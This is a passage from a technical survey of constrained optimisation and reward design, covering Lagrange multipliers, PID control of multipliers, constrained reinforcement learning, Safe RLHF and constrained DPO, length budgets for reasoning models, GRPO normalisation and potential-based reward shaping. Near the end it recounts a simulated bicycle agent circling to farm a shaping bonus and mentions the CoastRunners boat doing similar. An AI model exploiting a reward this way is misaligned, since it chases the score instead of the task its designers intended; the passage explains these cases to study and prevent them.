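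The plain Lagrangian method fails on the cosine problem. Suppose it minimises L = cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5) completely in each round, with a step size of 0.3. While λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the violation is 0.5, so λ rises by 0.15 a round. When λ reaches 1.05, the minimum jumps to 0. The constraint then has slack of 0.5, so λ falls to 0.9 and x jumps back to π/2. From then on x alternates between 0 and π/2 and never comes near π/6.

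The average of sin x over these rounds is 0.5, exactly the limit. The average of cos x is also 0.5, which is better than the 0.866 at π/6. Picking one of the two solutions at random each time would therefore meet the limit on average. But half of those choices would break the limit, so this doesn't work if every solution has to meet it.

Smaller steps don't fix the problem. With the correct multiplier of 0.577, the Lagrangian has a curvature of −1.15 at π/6, so the point is a local maximum and gradient descent moves away from it. Changes in the multiplier can push x back, but only after a delay. Ramirez and colleagues describe the result as two forces acting out of phase.

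The quadratic term of the augmented Lagrangian can turn the local maximum at π/6 into a local minimum. It adds a curvature of μ times the square of the sine's slope at that point, or 0.75μ. The total curvature, 0.75μ − 1.15, is positive once μ exceeds about 1.54.

It isn't yet the lowest point, because the total is lower at π/2 until μ exceeds about 4.6. Gradient descent also can't leave π/2 if it starts there. The sine is flat at that point, so the constraint has no effect on the slope, however large the multiplier and μ are, and the cosine keeps x where it is.

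### Controlling the multiplier

Oscillation is a familiar problem in control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a control input and the violation as the error it should correct. The usual update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising as long as there is any violation, so it is highest when the violation reaches zero. It then pushes the solution well inside the limit, and comes down only after the solution has spent some time there.

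The remedy is to respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated total. Leaving out the lower bound of zero, the update becomes

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + κᵢe(t) + κₚ[e(t) − e(t−1)],

where e is the violation and the two gains, κᵢ and κₚ, set the strength of each response. Suppose that κᵢ is 0.1, κₚ is 0.2, and the violation has just dropped from 4 to 2. The usual term adds 0.2 to the multiplier and the new one subtracts 0.4. The price is already coming down before the solution reaches the limit, which reduces the overshoot. This is a proportional-integral, or PI, controller. Stooke and colleagues also add a derivative term, which responds to how the trend itself is changing and makes it a PID controller, though they note that this term may be prone to instability.

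Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, speeds up ordinary training, but Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, explain why it can make a multiplier overshoot even more. Another remedy, resetting the multiplier to zero as soon as the solution satisfies the constraint, works badly when the measurement is noisy, because a single lucky reading removes the whole penalty.

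Sohrabi and colleagues compared several update rules on a classification problem with known optimal multipliers, using the best settings they could find for each rule. Only their version of the PI controller converged to the correct values, but every rule produced a classifier with perfect accuracy on the training data.

The results in reinforcement learning are mixed. Stooke and colleagues used a PID controller and reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, but *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, found no significant difference between a PID controller and the plain multiplier method, even after much tuning. In one driving task, the average safety cost was 13.7 with the controller and 16.7 without it, but the 99th percentile was 83 with it and 64 without.

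Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, showed that the controller and the augmented Lagrangian are closely related. For an equality constraint h(x) = 0, the argument takes only a few lines:

1. The slope of the augmented Lagrangian is f′(x) + (λ + μh(x))h′(x), so x responds to an effective price of λ + μh(x).
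2. Between one gradient step and the next, λ changes by ηh(t), where h(t) is the current violation.
3. The effective price therefore changes by ηh(t) + μ[h(t) − h(t−1)].

This is the PI update, with η as the integral gain and μ as the proportional gain. If their starting values match, the two methods produce the same sequence of points x. With inequality constraints, the sequences can differ because the methods apply the lower bound of zero at different places, but under standard conditions both have the same stable solutions.

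The result explains why a controller can solve the cosine problem. Ramirez and colleagues ran one with a proportional gain of 40, and it found the right answer for all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

The equivalence holds only with a single gradient step between multiplier updates. With several, every step after the first follows the plain Lagrangian, and the hilltop problem returns. The controller's gain also has to be high enough, and the threshold depends on the solution, which isn't known in advance. In the cosine problem, a limit of 0.5 needs a gain of 1.54, a limit of 0.8 needs 4.6, and a limit of 0.99 needs about 356. Setting a very high gain to be safe makes the problem ill-conditioned, as it does with the quadratic penalty. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien conclude that practitioners still have to tune the gain, though they can borrow existing schedules for the augmented Lagrangian.

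### Weights for escaping local optima

Adaptive weights have a separate history in discrete search, where a solution is a set of discrete choices and there is no gradient. In a satisfiability problem, for instance, the task is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list is true. Local search starts with some assignment and flips one value at a time to reduce the number of false clauses. It stops at a local optimum, where no single flip reduces that number further.

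Paul Morris's breakout method (1993) gives every constraint a weight, initially 1, and minimises the total weight of the violated ones. When the search is stuck, it adds 1 to the weight of each violated constraint and repeats this until some change lowers the total.

Take two variables, a and b, and the clauses "a or b", "not a, or b" and "a, or not b". Only one assignment satisfies all three:

| a | b | False clause | Total at first | Total after one increase |
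|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | a or b | 1 | 2 |
| true | false | not a, or b | 1 | 1 |
| false | true | a, or not b | 1 | 1 |
| true | true | none | 0 | 0 |

If both variables start as false, either flip repairs one clause and breaks another, so a search that accepts only improvements cannot move. Raising the weight of "a or b" to 2 makes either flip an improvement. The search then sets a to true, followed by b, which solves the problem. Many satisfiability solvers use clause weights this way, and some also lower them occasionally so that clauses that were hard to satisfy earlier do not dominate the search.

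Guided local search, which Christos Voudouris developed in his 1997 doctoral thesis, extends the idea to problems with an objective. It penalises features of a solution, and these need not be violations at all. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, the features are the roads in the tour and the cost of each is its length. When the search is stuck, the method calculates a utility for every road in the current tour,

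utility = cost / (1 + penalty count),

and adds 1 to the count of the road with the highest utility. The search then minimises the length of the tour plus a constant times the penalty counts of its roads.

Suppose a tour uses roads of 9, 6, 4 and 3 kilometres and the search stays stuck in it for several rounds. The first penalty goes to the 9-kilometre road, whose utility drops to 4.5. The second goes to the 6-kilometre road, the third to the 9-kilometre road again, and the fourth to the 4-kilometre road. The method penalises long roads first, but dividing by the penalty count keeps it from penalising the same one every time. Penalising the 9-kilometre road only makes the search try tours without it, and the best tour may well include it.

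The breakout method updates its weights much as a Lagrangian method updates a multiplier, by adding the violation. Choi, Lee and Stuckey (2000) similarly reformulated GENET, a forerunner of guided local search, as a Lagrangian method. But the weights have a different purpose. They only need to change enough to move the search out of its current local minimum, and their final values record where it got stuck. They have no correct values, because in a satisfiability problem an assignment that makes every clause true has a weighted total of zero, the lowest possible, whatever the weights are. The multiplier in the x² problem, by contrast, approaches a correct value of 2.

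### The case against adaptive weights

The main practical objection to adaptive methods is that they have more settings to tune. A fixed penalty needs one weight per constraint. The multiplier method has a step size for the network and another for the multiplier, and the right value of each depends on the other. A controller adds at least one more gain. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs of convergence in reinforcement learning have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so the policy may violate the constraint many times before the penalty takes full effect. This is a problem if violations during training do real damage, even if the final policy meets the limit.

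*Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that combines a quadratic penalty for violations with a logarithmic barrier for solutions well inside the limit. Each update scales the multiplier by a factor that depends on the violation or slack. With the scale parameter p set to 1, the factor is 1.5 for a violation of 0.5 and 0.25 for slack of 1. Because each training step uses only a small random batch of data, the method averages each new multiplier with earlier values.

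Random batches also introduce a bias. Suppose a constraint is exactly at its limit, but each measurement shows a violation of 1 or slack of 1 with equal chance. The penalty-barrier function gives 1.5 for the first and −0.55 for the second. The average is 0.48, so the method treats the constraint as violated. Any solution that meets this distorted constraint also meets the original one, but the bias may rule out solutions with a better objective. The bias shrinks proportionally as batches grow, so with batches of 100 it would be at most 0.005 in this example.

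Bosák and colleagues tested the method on eight problems. The most striking result was on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, where they required the average loss of every pair of classes to differ by no more than 0.1, giving 9,900 constraints. Their method reached a training loss of 0.001, against 4.577 for a leading augmented Lagrangian method. Guessing at random gives a loss of about 4.605, so the model trained with the augmented Lagrangian method had learned almost nothing. Its losses were similar across classes because it did badly on all of them. Ordinary training with no constraints also reached a loss near zero and met every limit, which shows that a good solution within the limits existed and the augmented Lagrangian method failed to find it.

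Three other problems included a fixed penalty for comparison. In each, a network had to satisfy a physical equation, and the constraints kept its error on the boundary and initial conditions below 0.0001. The table gives the training loss and the amount by which the worst constraint exceeded that limit:

| Equation | Fixed weight: loss | Fixed weight: excess | Penalty-barrier: loss | Penalty-barrier: excess |
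|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz | 0.153 | 0.0085 | 4,010 | 0.0001 |
| Burgers | 0.000 | 0.4901 | 0.000 | 0.0000 |
| Klein–Gordon | 14.4 | 79.9 | 0.252 | 0.0002 |

The adaptive method was clearly better on the last two equations. On the Helmholtz equation it almost met the limit but did not come close to solving the equation, while the fixed weight gave a good solution with a small boundary error of 0.0086. Ramirez and colleagues would answer that this is a reason to develop better constrained methods rather than change the problem. That is a fair reply if the limit really must be met, but an engineer who could tolerate the error would choose the fixed weight.

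These are the best results from a large search over settings, measured on training data, so the methods still need tuning. On the classification problems, Bosák and colleagues tried 360 configurations of their own method and 100 of the augmented Lagrangian method, and a larger share of the augmented Lagrangian configurations met the limits.

Such a method also isn't guaranteed to satisfy the constraints of a neural network. Bosák and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method settles at points where the slope of the distorted problem's Lagrangian is zero, but they don't prove that those points are feasible. They also construct a two-parameter problem on which their method and competing methods all fail. The network is a single unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training starts where the input is negative, small changes in the parameters affect neither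 the objective nor the constraint, so every gradient is zero and the parameters don't move, however far they are from the feasible region. A larger multiplier doesn't help, since it multiplies a slope of zero. Gradient descent with a fixed penalty would get stuck at the same point.

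## Limits on behaviour in reinforcement learning and language-model training

In reinforcement learning, a limit usually applies to the total cost of an episode, such as one drive or one response, and chance affects that total. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to another that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each action and a limit d:

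maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of the policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, discounted at the same rate as the rewards. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

The Lagrangian method works as before. In each round the agent collects a batch of episodes, and the algorithm makes two updates:

1. θ ← θ + α∇[J_R − λJ_C], which changes the policy's parameters θ so as to raise the return minus the priced cost.
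2. λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), the usual multiplier update, with the batch's average cost as the estimate of J_C.

If the operator of the self-driving car allows 0.5 collisions an hour and sets η to 10, the penalty rises by 3 when the latest batch averages 0.8 collisions an hour.

The car may break the limit many times before the fine is high enough. Joshua Achiam and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep each new policy within the limit during training too. Their method predicts how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the one that most increases predicted reward while keeping predicted cost within the limit. If the cost is 9, the limit is 10 and the best change for reward would add 3, the method looks for another that adds at most 1. If no small change can bring the policy back under the limit, that update only reduces the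 cost. The method also calculates a new multiplier for each update, so past violations don't build up and cause an overshoot.

The predictions are only approximate, so the guarantee is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a typical cap on the size of each update, the true cost can exceed the limit by up to about 1,400 times the largest expected extra cost of a single decision. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that the method often exceeded its limits and the plain Lagrangian method stayed within them more reliably.

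### No duality gap, but no right weight either

In the cosine problem, the multiplier method jumped between two solutions and met the limit only on average. In reinforcement learning, a policy can be designed to do the same. Careful driving earned 40 an hour with no collisions, and reckless driving earned 60 with one. If the limit is 0.5 collisions an hour, a coin toss each hour can decide how the car drives. The car then averages earnings of 50 and 0.5 collisions an hour, which exactly meets the limit.

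Because policies can mix in this way, the achievable pairs of cost and return form a convex set, however irregular the environment is. For any fine λ, the highest value of J_R − λ(J_C − d) over all policies is at least the best feasible return. The duality gap is the difference between the two when λ makes that highest value as low as possible. With a fine of 20, careful driving scores 40 + 10 and reckless driving scores 60 − 10. Both equal 50, the best feasible return, so the gap is zero. In the cosine problem, where mixing wasn't allowed, the gap is 0.366. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Santiago Paternain and colleagues (2019) used this convexity to prove that the gap is always zero over the set of all policies, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the limits with room to spare.

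A fixed fine of 20 doesn't solve the problem, because careful driving, reckless driving and every mixture of them then tie, and the optimiser may return the reckless policy, which breaks the limit. Reckless driving scores best at a fine of 19 and careful driving at 21, and no fine makes the coin toss the only best policy.

Language-model training usually adds a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. This penalty breaks ties between policies that would otherwise score equally. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. The model may choose A at most 30% of the time, which is also how often the reference model chooses it. Without the KL penalty, a multiplier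 of 1 on this constraint makes all policies tie. With a KL weight of 0.05, the same multiplier makes a single policy best, and that policy chooses A 30% of the time. The correct fixed multiplier would therefore work in this example, but it has to be accurate. At 0.9 the best policy chooses A 76% of the time, and at 1.1 only 5%.

A neural network also can't represent every policy, and averaging the parameters of a careful driving network and a reckless one doesn't produce a network that drives carefully half the time. Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap stays small if the network can closely imitate any policy. Their bound multiplies the imitation error by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. Even with a small gap, training may not find the best policy. The Lagrangian is concave over the set of all policies, so every local maximum is a global one, but Li and colleagues point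 out that this is no longer true when training adjusts a network's parameters.

### What an average limit permits

The coin-tossing car meets its limit of 0.5 collisions an hour, but it still drives recklessly half the time. A limit on the average can allow even worse behaviour. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 1 per episode. One policy has a cost of 1 in every episode, and another has a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and zero in the rest. Both average 1, so the algorithm selects whichever earns more reward, even if a cost of 100 stands for a fatal crash.

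To tell them apart, a designer can limit the average cost of the worst episodes, known as the conditional value at risk, or the share of episodes above some threshold:

| Measure | Cost of 1 every time | Cost of 100 once in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all episodes | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1 | 20 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 1 | 100 |
| Share of episodes above 10 | 0% | 1% |

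However, such measures need far more data, because only one episode in a hundred provides data on the worst 1%. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes will probably not occur in a batch of 1,000.

The choice of measure can change which method looks better. In *Saute RL*, for example, the PID controller had a lower average cost but a higher 99th percentile. The paper's own method replaces the limit on average cost with a budget for each episode. The algorithm subtracts each cost from the budget and shows the agent what remains, so the agent can become more careful as the budget runs low. Once the budget is gone, a large penalty replaces the reward. The designer still has to choose that penalty, and the agent may exceed the budget while learning.

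A stricter approach enforces a limit at every step. A filter can check each proposed action and replace unsafe ones with safe ones before the agent acts. This prevents violations instead of penalizing them, but it requires a reliable prediction of what each action will do.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, still limit the average cost, but set the cost to 1 if an episode breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of episodes with a violation, so a limit of 0.01 allows violations in at most one episode in a hundred. This limit is easy to understand and set, but a scraped bumper has the same cost as a multi-car crash.

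Worst-case limits can also apply to faulty inputs. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) require the return to stay above a set level even if an adversary slightly changes what the agent observes. Existing methods add a robustness term with a fixed weight. Andam and colleagues interpret this weight as a multiplier that is held constant, and they let it adapt instead.

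The worst-case return takes a lot of computation, so upper bounds on the loss that an adversary can cause are used instead. One bound is the average change in action probabilities multiplied by 2/(1 − γ)² and by the largest reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000. The loss can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once the adversary shifts half a percentage point of probability on average.

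### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Josef Dai and colleagues brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators who give a single preference have to decide for themselves how much harm a helpful answer may do. Dai and colleagues instead collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the first set and a cost model on the second, then trained the language model to maximise reward minus λ times cost, adjusting λ during training as usual.

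Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain why Safe RLHF and most of its successors limit the average cost of responses. Ideally every response would have a cost of zero or less, but they consider that too hard to enforce with neural networks. Because costs can be negative, limiting only the average lets safe responses offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero. In the model that Du and colleagues use, an annotator would call a response unsafe 27% of the time at a cost of −1, 50% at zero and 99.99% at 9. A system could therefore meet the limit while giving a plainly unsafe answer to one prompt in ten, even if the cost model made no errors.

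### Constraints without a reward model

Safe RLHF trains three models: a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Du and colleagues reduce this to two with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β. For that policy, the difference in reward between two responses equals β times the change in their log probability ratio relative to the reference model. A model trained on preferences with DPO therefore contains the reward information in its probabilities.

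There are no comparisons that combine helpfulness and harm in the right proportion, so the method works around this:

1. Train a model π_r on the helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. Its probabilities now give the difference in reward between any two responses.
2. Let π be the best policy for reward minus λ times cost. The same formula applies to π and that combined score.
3. Subtract one formula from the other. The rewards and the reference model cancel, which leaves

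 c(A) − c(B) = (β/λ)[ln(π_r(A)/π(A)) − ln(π_r(B)/π(B))].

4. Train π so that these cost differences predict which response the annotators judged less safe.

The second model thus learns to give unsafe responses a lower probability than the first model did. With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, a cost difference of 1 lowers the log odds of the less safe response by 20. Small changes to each token's probability can add up to a shift of this size, because the probability of a whole response is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

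Despite the method's name, most of the experiments kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Du and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Safe RLHF's data and scored the results with its reward and cost models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their models did better than all the others they tested. On Safe RLHF's own test prompts, they did worse than Beaver-v3, Dai and colleagues' model. But Du and colleagues needed only one 96-gigabyte GPU, while Beaver-v3 needed eight 80-gigabyte ones.

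An adaptive version started from the λ = 2 model and updated the multiplier using an existing cost model. Training took 20 steps and less than an hour on four GPUs. Du and colleagues report a clear improvement over the fixed weight, but this is hard to reconcile with their tables. The λ = 3 version scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness. On the same test prompts and with the same scoring models, the adaptive version did worse on both, scoring −3.0 and −10.0 at its chosen limit.

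It was also very sensitive to the limit:

| Cost limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

Du and colleagues chose a cost limit of 1.495 for the trade-off it gave, much as a developer would choose a penalty weight. The cost comes from a learned model, and a value of 1.495 has no clear meaning. This weakens the argument of Ramirez and colleagues that a limit has a clear meaning and a weight does not.

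They also prove that the return and the violation approach their ideal values as data and training rounds increase. The proof treats the policy as a table of probabilities for every prompt and response, not as a neural network. The result is for a policy picked at random from all the rounds, whereas a developer would normally deploy the last one.

### Length budgets

Length is easier to limit than harm because a program can count tokens exactly. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a budget B for the average number of tokens in a response. After each batch, the multiplier changes by η(L̄/B − 1), where L̄ is the average length. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an average of 2,400 raises the multiplier by 0.2η.

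The plain Lagrangian would subtract λ(L − B)/B from the reward of a response with L tokens, where B is the token budget. This term is negative for responses under the budget, so with B = 2,000 a 200-token answer would get a bonus of 0.9λ whether or not it was correct. In one run with this formula, responses shrank to under 10 tokens and training accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. Liu and colleagues therefore penalise only the excess over the budget. The plain version did recover in that run, and its final accuracy and length were almost the same as with their version. With another model the difference lasted. At a budget of 1,500 tokens, their version gave 48.3% accuracy with 2,119 tokens, against 47.4% with 3,281 for the plain version.

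LACONIC also caps the multiplier at B/(L_max − B), where B is the token budget and L_max is the longest response allowed in training. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. With a higher multiplier, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens would score below zero, which is worse than the zero given to a short wrong answer.

The cut-off changes the problem, so the result may not be the best within the budget. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the loss in accuracy is at most B/L_max. With the same numbers, this bound is 50 percentage points, and they acknowledge that it is often loose.

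The measured results are much better. These are averages over four mathematics benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the fixed weights used a budget of 1,000:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| No length penalty | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| Fixed weight 0.001 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
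| Fixed weight 0.01 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed weight 0.05 | 41.5% | 1,528 |

LACONIC with a budget of 1,000 produces responses of similar length to those from the fixed weight of 0.05, but its accuracy is more than five points higher. A likely reason is that its multiplier can fall to zero once responses are short enough, so training then concentrates on correctness. However, Liu and colleagues tried only three fixed weights, and a value between 0.01 and 0.05 might have done better. With an 8-billion-parameter model, LACONIC cut response length by 46% compared with ordinary training, and accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.2%.

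The budget applies to the average over the training questions and may not hold for others. The model trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens used 1,556 on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, but 3,976 on the harder AIME competition. For a user who asks only hard questions, the average would be about twice the budget.

### How normalisation distorts the multiplier

A penalty weight of 0.001 should have had almost no effect in the LACONIC experiment, since the largest possible penalty was 0.003. But accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with no penalty. This may be due to chance, or to the way the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scales rewards.

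GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

Suppose all four answers to a question are correct, but one is long enough to have λ subtracted from its score. With λ = 0.001, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.999, and normalising them gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The advantages would be the same with λ = 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. If another question has two correct answers and two wrong ones, all within the length budget, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A penalty of 0.001 therefore affects training about as strongly as correctness does.

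Girgis and colleagues analyse this problem in general. When GRPO normalises the combined score, a cost with multiplier λ has an effective weight of λσ_C/σ_S, where σ_C and σ_S are the standard deviations of that cost and of the combined score within the group. Changing one multiplier changes σ_S and therefore the effective weight of every other term in the score. LACONIC normalises the combined score in this way.

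Their solution is to normalise the reward and each cost separately, then combine them using the multipliers. In the example, the reward doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing, and the long answer gets an advantage of −0.0017, which is proportional to λ.

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian either. With a multiplier of λ, normalisation gives an answer that breaks a rule a penalty of 2.65λ if it is the only one of eight to do so, but a penalty of λ if four of the eight do. The multiplier therefore no longer measures the true trade-off between reward and the constraint. But its update still uses the measured rate of violations, so it continues to rise until the policy meets the limit.

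One experiment compared combined and separate normalisation in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. When GRPO normalised the combined score, a fixed lava weight of just 0.01 kept the agent off the lava almost entirely. With separate normalisation, lava contact changed gradually with the weight, and the agent reached the goal more often.

They also trained a driving model with 3 billion parameters. In three separate constraints, they required at least 99% of drives to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and go in the right direction. The table gives results on difficult test scenes, where the overall score also counts progress and comfort:

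| Training | No at-fault collision | Within drivable area | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Best fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Adaptive, combined normalisation | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Adaptive, separate normalisation | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Adaptive, no group normalisation | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

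The first two measures are for real scenes. All four fixed-weight runs finished with a lower overall score than the starting model, though Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of weights. Separate normalisation improved the adaptive method, especially on the synthetic scenes. The older algorithm in the last row, which trains an additional network to predict returns, was the best at avoiding collisions.

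None of these models met the collision or drivable-area limit on the test scenes. The model with separate normalisation had an at-fault collision in 4.3% of the real scenes, more than four times the permitted rate, and in 14.7% of the synthetic scenes.

In a third experiment, on school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues reversed LACONIC's arrangement by rewarding short answers and making correctness a constraint. With a 7-billion-parameter model, normalising the reward and the constraint separately raised accuracy from 73% to 89%, but lengthened answers from 120 tokens to 257. The reward for brevity had evidently outweighed the constraint when GRPO normalised the combined score.

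### Making the last model the good one

Even when a multiplier method works on average, its final policy may be poor, because the policy and the multiplier can circle around the solution. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a family of simple problems. In the smallest, one player chooses x to maximise xy, the other chooses y to minimise it, and the solution is x = y = 0. If, in each round, x rises by half of y while y falls by half of x, players starting from (1, 0) move to (1, −0.5), then (0.75, −1), then (0.25, −1.375). Their distance from the solution grows by 12% a round and is about 3 after ten rounds.

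Optimistic methods correct each step by predicting where the other player is going. If g(t) is the current slope, the step uses 2g(t) − g(t−1), which assumes that the latest change will continue. In this example, the players are 0.24 from the solution after ten rounds. For a multiplier, the correction is the same as a PI controller with equal gains.

Li and colleagues prove that their version converges to the solution over the set of all policies. For neural networks, they prove that it ends up within some distance of the solution, and that this distance depends on the errors in each update.

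In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed avoiding the oscillation by finding the multiplier before training. With a KL penalty, a formula gives the best policy at any λ, so a developer can estimate the right multiplier from the reference model's responses and then train once with that weight. Li and colleagues object that the formula describes the best of all policies, which a neural network may not be able to reach.

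They tested the optimistic method on a 7-billion-parameter language model, using Safe RLHF's data and its reward and cost models. They trained the policy in the usual way and applied the correction to the multiplier. Their charts show higher reward and better safety than with the ordinary method, as measured by the same two models that supplied the training signal. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. A developer who saw such instability would probably reduce the step sizes first, and the comparison doesn't show whether the optimistic method would still have an advantage after that.

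## Reward shaping that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Penalties and limits change which behaviour scores best, whereas classical reward shaping is meant to keep the best behaviour the same and make it faster to learn. When the real reward comes so late that trial and error rarely reaches it, the designer adds smaller rewards along the way.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that steers at random will almost never reach a distant goal, so they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres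 around its starting point. It earned rewards on the half of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

Here the original goal was fine and the bonus meant to help caused the problem, unlike in CoastRunners, where the boat circled because the game's own score was a poor proxy.

Some simple numbers show how this happens. Suppose the rider is one step from a goal worth 3, the discount factor is 0.9, and each step closer to the goal earns a bonus of 1. Riding to the goal earns 3 + 1 = 4. The rider could also move away to a distance of two steps, come back, and repeat this forever. The steps away earn nothing and the steps back earn 1 each, so the return is

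0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74.

Circling earns more reward, although the rider never arrives. A bonus below about 0.8 would have been safe, but the safe level depends on the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling with a bonus of 1 would earn 49.7, and the bonus would have to be below about 0.06 to be safe.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that needs no such tuning. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns

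F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential works like height on a map. Climbing earns a bonus, and going back down costs about as much.

Suppose the potentials are 0 at the goal, −1 one step away and −2 two steps away. The rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step away to goal | 3 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1 | 4 |
| One step away to two | 0 | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8 | −0.8 |
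| Two steps away to one | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 | 1.1 |

Finishing still earns 4. Each lap of the circle now earns −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, and an endless series of laps is worth 0.19/(1 − 0.81) = 1. Finishing is therefore worth 3 more than circling, the same difference as without any bonus, when finishing was worth 3 and circling 0.

The theorem says that this always works: every policy that is optimal with the bonuses is optimal without them, and vice versa. To prove it, add up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

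[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The sum telescopes: each potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as N grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). In the example this is 1, the amount that both finishing and circling gained. The agent can't change the potential of the state it starts from, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

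Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal when the bonuses are removed. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return with the bonuses also falls 0.1 short without them.

The γ in the formula is easy to leave out. If the bonus is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the potentials no longer cancel exactly, and the agent in effect receives (1 − γ)Φ(s) for every step it spends in state s, so it may linger where the potential is high.

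### In what sense no other bonus will do

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. For each such bonus, there is some task in which it changes the best policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

Bonuses that aren't potential-based can still be harmless for some goals. In the numerical example, the bicycle bonus of 1 would have been harmless if the goal had been worth more than 3.74. But it isn't harmless for every goal, because the bonuses around the loop add up to a positive total, which makes circling better than reaching a goal that is worth little enough. With a potential-based bonus, a round trip gains nothing, as with gravity. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) makes this comparison mathematical by treating potential shaping as the gradient of a function on a network of states, and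 uses this to strengthen the 1999 result about when no other added reward is always safe.

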